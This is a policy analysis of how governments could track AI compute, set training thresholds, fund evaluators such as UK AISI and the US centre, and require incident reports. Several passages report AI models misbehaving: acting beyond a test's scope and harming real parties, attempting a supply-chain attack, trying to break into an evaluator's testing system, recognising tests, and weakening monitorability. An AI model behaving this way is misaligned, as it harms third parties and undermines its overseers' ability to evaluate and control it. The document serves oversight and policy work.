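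Operators, electricity companies and planning offices know where the data centres are and how much power they draw, which is a good guide to computing capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill, is broadly similar. On these figures, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%, and adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still left the total under half.

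The company that owns a data centre is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. A public register of sites and owners would have listed those chips under xAI, a competitor. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but governments mostly don't.

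Only the developer knows the last two items, the size of a training run and the split of compute between research and customers. Outsiders can use spending as a rough check. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

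| What to track | Who holds the data | Use if research-led | Use if deployment-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers, memory suppliers, export officials | Which countries could support a large research effort | How much AI work the economy could buy |
| Data centre sites | Operators, electricity companies, planning offices | Where a large research effort could be running | Demand for power, land and water |
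| Cloud customers | Cloud companies | Which developer controls the chips | Which industries are buying AI |
| Size of a training run | The developer | Early notice of a new model | Little, since use matters more than size |
| Research and serving split | The developer, and an auditor if there is one | How many AI researchers and experiments a company can run | How much capacity is left for customers |

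### Research capacity and serving capacity

If research labs lead the transformation, the figure to watch is the compute that one company can give to research. It limits how many AI researchers the company can run and how many experiments they can try, and the two uses compete for the same chips. How an official should read the total depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, a dispute covered in the first section. If it cannot, the danger depends mostly on the chips available for experiments, and a count of potential AI researchers exaggerates it.

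On the deployment-led account, the important limit is serving capacity, the compute available to run models for users. In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated this limit in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They based the estimate on the supply of memory, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory restricts how many AI chips companies can make. They calculated how many current Nvidia chips the projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 would support, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. The result, which also appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 million to 171 million agents running at the same time on the most capable models.

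An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, so Li and Bye estimate that agents in that range would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that takes less compute to run, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These figures are upper limits because they assign all the memory to agents. Li and Bye assume elsewhere that 20% of the compute earns revenue from customers. At that share, the range falls to roughly 7 million to 34 million agents, working as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees. It is unclear whether customers would buy that much labour. Selling that 20% at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps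 growing fivefold annually. Li and Bye accept that the result could be a glut. A labour ministry that believes the fast version of the deployment-led account should follow chip supply closely. On the slow version, organisations rather than chips limit the pace, so surveys of employers would be more useful.

By this estimate, a company with a tenth of these chips could run roughly 1.7 million to 8.6 million AI researchers at once if it used half of that share to run them. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions.

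A government that counted only operations per second would misjudge inference capacity. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and both have improved faster than raw speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute rose 2.6-fold over the same period. Cheaper models add to the growth in capacity, and Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

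### How a company could report its split

Some of this information is beginning to come out voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for the company to share with the public, one of which is how it allocates compute. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). It estimated that in one week in July, AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). One company's estimate for one week is thin evidence, but it shows that a developer can produce these figures.

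*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular, audited disclosures of how companies use their chips. A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the time taken. It would convert different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not, such as serving customers or checking for misuse. It would also estimate how many chips sat idle, then publish the totals. Larsen and Dean want the disclosures mainly so that companies can shift compute away from capabilities research and prove to one another that they have done so. A government could also use the figures to see how much AI is available to the rest of the economy, even if it never intends to slow AI development.

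Sorting the jobs is the difficult part, because an experiment on making a model more reliable, for example, may also make it more capable, and a company with a limit to meet would be tempted to relabel its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because companies would then have no reason to move compute into safety work or to give outsiders access to their models. Their compromise leans towards over-counting but ignores activities that use little compute. That is sensible for a limit, but a rougher definition would do for statistics alone, provided companies kept it the same from year to year.

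### What export controls reveal

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese AI. The controls also create records, because a seller that needs a licence has to say what it is selling and to whom. IFP recommends building on this by having the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, make sure chipmakers know their customers and keep a registry of AI chips based on the chipmakers' information. IFP also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chips to confirm their location without revealing what they are computing. It argues that reliable location checks could allow more exports to friendly countries, so this form of tracking might help AI spread.

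Current controls leave large gaps. IFP estimates that the United States and its partners can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in chips each side can use is only about tenfold. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, production for front companies in third countries, and cloud services. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. A registry of chip sales would have shown that those chips were in Thailand but not who was using them, so a registry needs to be paired with cloud companies' customer records.

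Export controls are in one respect a poor foundation for tracking, because they give buyers a reason to hide purchases and China a reason to build its own supply chain. American officials would see little of either. A government that mainly wanted good data would collect it from every buyer, friendly or not, and attach as few penalties as possible to honest answers.

### Thresholds written into law

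Tracking produces information and need not restrict anyone. A compute threshold is a legal rule that imposes duties on a developer once a training run passes a set number of operations. People often discuss the two together, but either can exist without the other, and the recent problems with thresholds affect tracking much less.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

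California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027.

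A developer can calculate whether a training run will cross a compute threshold before the run starts, and that figure is harder to dispute than the result of a capability test. A threshold also spares most small companies. Its weakness is that the capability gained from a given number of operations keeps changing.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold meant to identify frontier models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so the comparison with California's definition is fair. A reply on the same forum notes that "most" does not rule out the largest models, such as Mythos, having exceeded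 the threshold.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone can miss strong models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which he thinks would affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently. The company deserves some credit for proposing a rule that would affect it more. But a lower threshold might not have helped with Hugging Face, since IFP argues that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

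### What sixfold efficiency does in two years

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so developers can reach a given level of capability with a sixth of the compute they needed a year earlier. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, and at a tenfold rate the figure would be 10²⁴.

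Cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. Legislators would have to repeat the cut every 15 months to keep pace, and each cut would bring in more universities and small companies with ordinary models.

The physical traces of training a model to a given capability also shrink over time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If a training run achieves a third of that, 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 39,000 chips, which would draw roughly 43 megawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips. Two years later, the same capability would need about 1,100 chips and little more than one megawatt, a power draw that would not stand out on an industrial estate.

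Training budgets are also growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed one such threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections depend on outside estimates of training compute, which Anthropic says have generally been too high for its own models. Even so, a rule written for a handful of companies could end up covering many more, while missing smaller models with the abilities that worried lawmakers.

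Several fixes are possible. McCandlish suggests that regulators also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), shared his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. However, pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A law could also apply to a company's total research compute instead of its largest run. This suits the research-led account better, because thousands of experiments matter as much as one big model, and a company that trains more efficiently would still be covered as long as it kept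 buying chips.

### Checking what chips are doing

Everything so far relies on companies telling the truth. For its own companies, a government can probably manage with audits and the threat of prosecution. IFP's concern is agreements between countries or between rivals, where each side gains by cheating. Without better technology, it argues, such agreements would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It describes four approaches to checking how a data centre uses its chips:

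- Metering devices would record a few signals, such as how much power the chips draw, and use them to infer what kind of work is running.
- Security features inside the chips would let an owner prove particular claims about how it uses them.
- Spot checks would rerun a small sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.
- An AI inspector that both sides trust would read confidential material, report only whether the agreement had been kept, and then have its memory wiped.

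None of these is ready. IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technical AI verification, and that is an optimistic figure. It wants a consortium of government and industry to provide test hardware and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. That seems the right sort of test, since the technology would be useful only against people trying to defeat it. The Cold War precedent is Project Vela, an American research programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

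Privacy is a serious objection even to simpler tracking. Larsen and Dean's proposed logs may hold a job's data and transcripts of a model's output, which could include customers' medical records or a rival's trade secrets. IFP's designs are meant to release only a yes or no, or signals too coarse to reveal content. Nobody has yet shown that a coarse signal can distinguish forbidden research from ordinary work when a company is trying to hide the difference.

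Research into verification is fairly cheap. IFP estimates that the ideal cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, well under 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Fitting verification devices to every large data centre would cost far more, and most of that money would be wasted if wide deployment leads the transformation. Funding prototypes therefore risks little money, but the case for requiring the devices everywhere is weak unless the evidence that research labs will lead becomes much stronger.

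The December disclosure strengthened the brittleness objection. backslashN argues that the disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. Some of these agreements would let companies publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous training runs fit into smaller clusters each year, inspectors have to watch more sites, and missing one matters more. Verification also covers only the data centres that each side has declared. IFP would have intelligence agencies look for undeclared ones with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of the chip supply chain, which should work better for a site with a million chips than for one with a thousand.

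This objection is weaker against tracking the research loop itself. Running millions of AI researchers still takes an enormous number of chips, even if training one does not, and the companies closest to doing this are among the largest chip buyers. Compute data is therefore probably a better warning of a software explosion than of a dangerous model in a small laboratory.

### What tracking misses

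People can download open-weight models, which are typically some months behind the best closed ones, and run them on their own machines. No cloud company has a record of these users, and no statistic records the use. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments leave out gaming chips, although some AI developers use them. A hospital that runs a small diagnostic model on its own server also goes unrecorded, and if wide deployment leads the transformation, a good deal of the harm and benefit may come from systems like that. Officials would learn about the hospital's model from the hospital's regulator.

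AI capability can also spread without the transfer of chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes the developer very little compute. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this without permission could add about seven months to America's lead. Someone who stole a finished model's weights would not need to train the model at all.

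Even a perfect count of chips gives little information about how they are used. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that only about half of Meta's compute was used for frontier AI. Much of the rest went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

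## Building the capacity to test AI systems

Chip records can show who could build a powerful model, but someone has to run the model to learn what it does. An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models and reports to people other than the developer. Some evaluators are public, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, and others are independent, such as METR and Apollo Research. A public evaluator is the nearest real equivalent of the shared monitoring capacity in the worked example, which had some value on both accounts. How well it fills that role depends on how much of its work is useful on both.

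### From access to a decision

A tester's access to a model limits what an evaluation can find. A tester with an ordinary customer account sees the model with its safeguards on, so refusals can hide what it is able to do. With deeper access, the tester can switch the safeguards off, read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and try versions the developer has not released. The same evaluator can get different access from different companies. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

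Tests of dangerous capability measure the harm a model could do if someone wanted it to. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI has tracked cyber skills since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. The newer ones simulate whole multi-step attacks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes that model as a step up on earlier ones.

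Behavioural tests check whether a model causes harm that nobody requested. Souly and colleagues had each model act as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use.

Trials with human users measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Their results can contradict a benchmark. IFP cites research in which current models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues put 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is weak reassurance about today's models,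 which are much better than those tested, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. But it does show that a model's high score on written questions is a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help.

Somebody has to be able to act on an evaluator's report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how one federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Neither the American nor the British AI evaluator can set binding standards or stop a release. Information doesn't always reach the right people either. According to IFP, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

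### Tests for a research-led future

If research labs lead the transformation, testing AI systems at public release is too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so an evaluator that tested only released products would have missed them.

One early test is not enough either. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models can complete tasks almost six times as long as a year-old test result would indicate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5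 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

The evaluator also needs tests of research ability. It can give a model and human researchers the same open research problem, with a fixed budget of time and chips for the model, and compare the results. Anthropic did this on a problem in AI safety and reported that its models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, over five to seven days. Two people are a very small control group, and the company chose both the problem and the measure. An outside evaluator could repeat the test with more people and with problems the company had never seen.

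Sabotage by AI systems that do safety research matters because these systems will help shape their successors. UK AISI shared early results from its sabotage tests in November 2025, then improved and expanded the set of scenarios, which simulate a model at work inside an AI company. It used these methods to test pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. Most evaluators would struggle to build these scenarios because doing so requires knowing how AI companies work internally.

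### Trials for a deployment-led future

If wide deployment leads the transformation, the important facts are about how a particular tool works in a particular workplace. The best way to learn them is a field trial, in which the evaluator randomly chooses which classes, wards or offices get the tool and compares results that people care about.

Tutoring is a good example because AI models do so well on school and university questions that, judging by benchmarks, any student with access to one should improve. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., October 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to roughly the 36th percentile.

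The reverse happened in Sierra Leone, where eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Google DeepMind reported this result for its own company's product in June 2026, so an independent repeat would be useful. The two trials differed in the tool, the students and the teacher's role, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. An education ministry would learn more from a trial in its own schools than from either of these.

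Field trials are slow, and developers may replace a model before the results are available. The results keep some of their value, because a trial measures how people work with a tool as well as how good the tool is, and people's habits change more slowly than models.

Reliability needs to be tested separately from accuracy on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average was 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The lower figure matters more to a clinic that asks similar questions all day. However, the exam was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary work is probably lower than 14%. Nearly three quarters of the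 errors came from visual perception, so they matter more for radiology than for payroll.

### Inputs that serve both accounts

The table separates the resources that an evaluator could use under either account from the tests that mostly suit one.

| Input or test | Use if research labs lead | Use if wide deployment leads |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Test unreleased models | Check vendors' claims and help regulators design trials |
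| Secure computing | Contain dangerous agents and protect unreleased models | Protect patients' and pupils' records |
| Legal access | Reach internal models, repeatedly | Reach the products that hospitals and firms buy |
| Links to sector regulators | Warn banks, utilities and health agencies early | Find trial sites and act on the results |
| Research-ability and sabotage tests | Essential | Little |
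| Field trials | Little, because they take too long | Essential |
| Reliability tests | Some, for long unsupervised tasks | Essential |
| Uplift trials | Measure help with weapons or hacking | Measure help with ordinary work |

Staff are probably the most transferable input, but they are not interchangeable. An aide to Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. Neither kind of expert would necessarily know how to run a trial on a hospital ward.

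The need for secure computing became obvious in the summer of 2026. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with the model's cyber safeguards off and with internet access, which was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something other people's systems rely on.

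UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so restricting it makes tests safer but less realistic.

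### The American centre

The American evaluator of AI systems is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and, before taking its current name, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most proposals about it.

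NIST's AI testing centre, CAISSI, has modest powers. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. NIST also expects the centre to be industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These jobs conflict because the centre has a reason to stay on good terms with companies that can refuse its tests.

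The centre's access to models has still widened. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports that on 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Its taskforce on national security testing included more than ten agencies by May, according to NIST, and the centre has agreed to support evaluations when the government buys AI for its own use. Supporting these evaluations would be valuable if wide deployment leads the transformation, although they would cover only the AI that the government itself uses.

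The centre's new director lasted only days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political pressure will shape or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it influence and money.

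The centre has also become less open, though how much is unclear. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (26 June 2026) asked the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST lists newer items, including one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Most likely, the centre still publishes guidance and work on Chinese models but no longer publishes work on American ones.

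Trump's executive order of 2 June moved some of the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

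### The British institute

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's science and technology ministry. Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times the American centre's $10 million. It also has no power to require developers to hand over a model. It hopes to help write technical practices that could later become formal standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

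AISI has money, three years of experience and the cooperation of AI companies. In 2026 it tested unreleased Anthropic models, published an account of its own security failure and investigated why the model had misbehaved. An evaluator that publishes its own mistakes is easier to trust. But AISI's access depends on companies' goodwill, and a company that expected a bad result could stop cooperating. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement for the United States, with continuous testing by government and independent experts and an independent audit before release. Cantwell has not yet produced a bill or settled how to enforce the framework.

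### What 184 staff and $84 million would buy

IFP recommends that Congress give the American centre 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. It estimates that staff would account for about $64 million of this, at about $350,000 each including benefits and support. The rest comes from adding 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress urged appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work, noting that the centre's $10 million came out of $1.85 billion for the whole agency. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks would pay for a basic version of the centre. The America First Policy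 Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, told lawmakers it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP calculates that the centre would get $850 million if the United States matched the UK's spending as a share of its government budget.

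IFP argues persuasively that $84 million is cheap, since it is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. The division of the money is more debatable. Compute gets eight per cent, or less than $6 million, which Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a little over an hour in the third quarter of 2026. This may be enough for question sets and simulated attacks, but testing research ability properly requires having the model train other models, which uses a lot of chips. The centre would have to borrow compute from the companies it was testing. IFP calls the budget a minimum and expects that managing automated AI research would need far more.

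The plan also covers little of the deployment side. IFP divides the work into hiring experts, building tests and standards, monitoring AI progress, and sharing the findings, with no programme of trials in hospitals, schools or firms. Its estimate includes links to health, cyber and finance agencies, but mainly so that the centre can warn them about security risks. A government that wanted to prepare for both accounts would have to add field trials, either by paying for more staff at the centre or by funding sector regulators to run them.

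IFP cares more about the centre's autonomy than about its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official and to place some of its staff inside the frontier developers, where they could see research projects and internal deployments. The centre's informal reporting to the White House gives it something like that direct line, but not the autonomy. Staff working inside a company would learn a great deal but might adopt its views, so it would be sensible to rotate them.

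### Models that suspect a test

A behaviour test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests where, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily behave differently in those cases, since it could consider the possibility without acting on it. Some of the scenarios may also have looked artificial.

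Anthropic's audits of the same model came closer to measuring an effect. A judge model marked 43% of the transcripts as ones where awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not estimate how large the change in behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. The objection seems fair, because without that estimate nobody knows how much to discount the results.

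A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter if models recognise when they are being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would behave badly in real use, and the evaluator's test catches 90% of bad models and never fails a good one. If the model passes, the chance that it is bad drops to about 2%. But if half of the bad models recognise the test and behave well, a pass only lowers the chance to about 12%. Apollo Research (2026) worries that this problem will get worse, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have noticed the test.

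Evaluators can rely more on a failed behaviour test than on a passed one. A company could explain away AISI's summer incident by arguing that Mythos 5 believed the people it attacked were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test to check this. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

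Reading a model's reasoning is one of the best defences against these problems, but it is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Tests that wear out

Once a model passes every level of a test, the evaluator learns only that its ability is at least as high as the hardest level. This happened to AISI in 2026, when a newer version of Claude Mythos completed all of AISI's cyberattack simulations. IFP assumes that the centre's tests could run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them and then move to other work. AISI's experience suggests that tests will need major updates sooner, at least for cyber skills, so a realistic budget would continue to fund many of the engineers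 who build them.

Models also cheat on tests, and an evaluator that does not look for cheating will sometimes record it as skill. UK AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its other tests, but it treats the count as a lower bound because the monitor misses some cases.

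The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues against making pre-release tests the main form of control. It would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. In a staged deployment, a developer opens a model to a small group and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. This suits a product being released to hospitals or banks, but it is harder to apply inside the company that built the model, where thousands of copies may be doing research on the first day.

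## Disclosure duties, incident reports and whistleblower protection

Most AI failures happen outside evaluations, where a developer's staff or people using AI at work see them, and officials learn of them only if somebody speaks up. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or hand over information on a schedule, such as its plan for managing serious risks. An incident report describes one failure soon after it happens. Whistleblower protection covers employees who pass on information their company has withheld.

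Incident reporting duties seem easy to justify whether research labs or wide deployment lead the transformation, because they don't stop anyone from building or using AI. But the rules in force leave a gap. American state laws cover catastrophes at a few frontier developers, while the EU AI Act's main incident rules cover harm from products on the market. A serious failure inside a laboratory that injures nobody can fall outside both sets of rules, as one did in July 2026.

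### What each rule requires

| Rule | Who reports | What sets off the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
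| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Much the same list | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National market regulators | 2 to 15 days |
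| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, tampering with weights, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Dangerous behaviour, dangerous abilities and some near misses | The Commerce Department | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent |

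The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evaded control. A diagnostic tool that harmed 500 patients in separate cases would not meet this definition.

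SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal deployment. They must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. Quarterly reporting is frequent by the standards of most regulation, but it would be infrequent if AI started to speed up its own development. Chan and colleagues think progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. Each summary would then cover what would take two and a half years at today's pace.

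Signing Europe's code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. They are also supposed to look for incidents in places such as police reports and social media, and to make it easy for users to report them.

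Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers serious incident reports, is the rule best suited to a deployment-led future. It applies to companies that supply AI for uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and education. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. The national regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. However, EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

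Much less happens after a report in California, where SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to make a developer fix anything. The office will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027, so a rival laboratory with the same weakness could wait many months to read about it and might not recognise it even then.

### Two bills in the House

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Republican Jay Obernolte, would create a national version of California's scheme. It drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control lead to death or injury, so only one of its four reporting triggers requires harm. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave developers 15 days to report an incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The new bill gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to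 believe an incident has happened, and requires them to state whether it involved internal use. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

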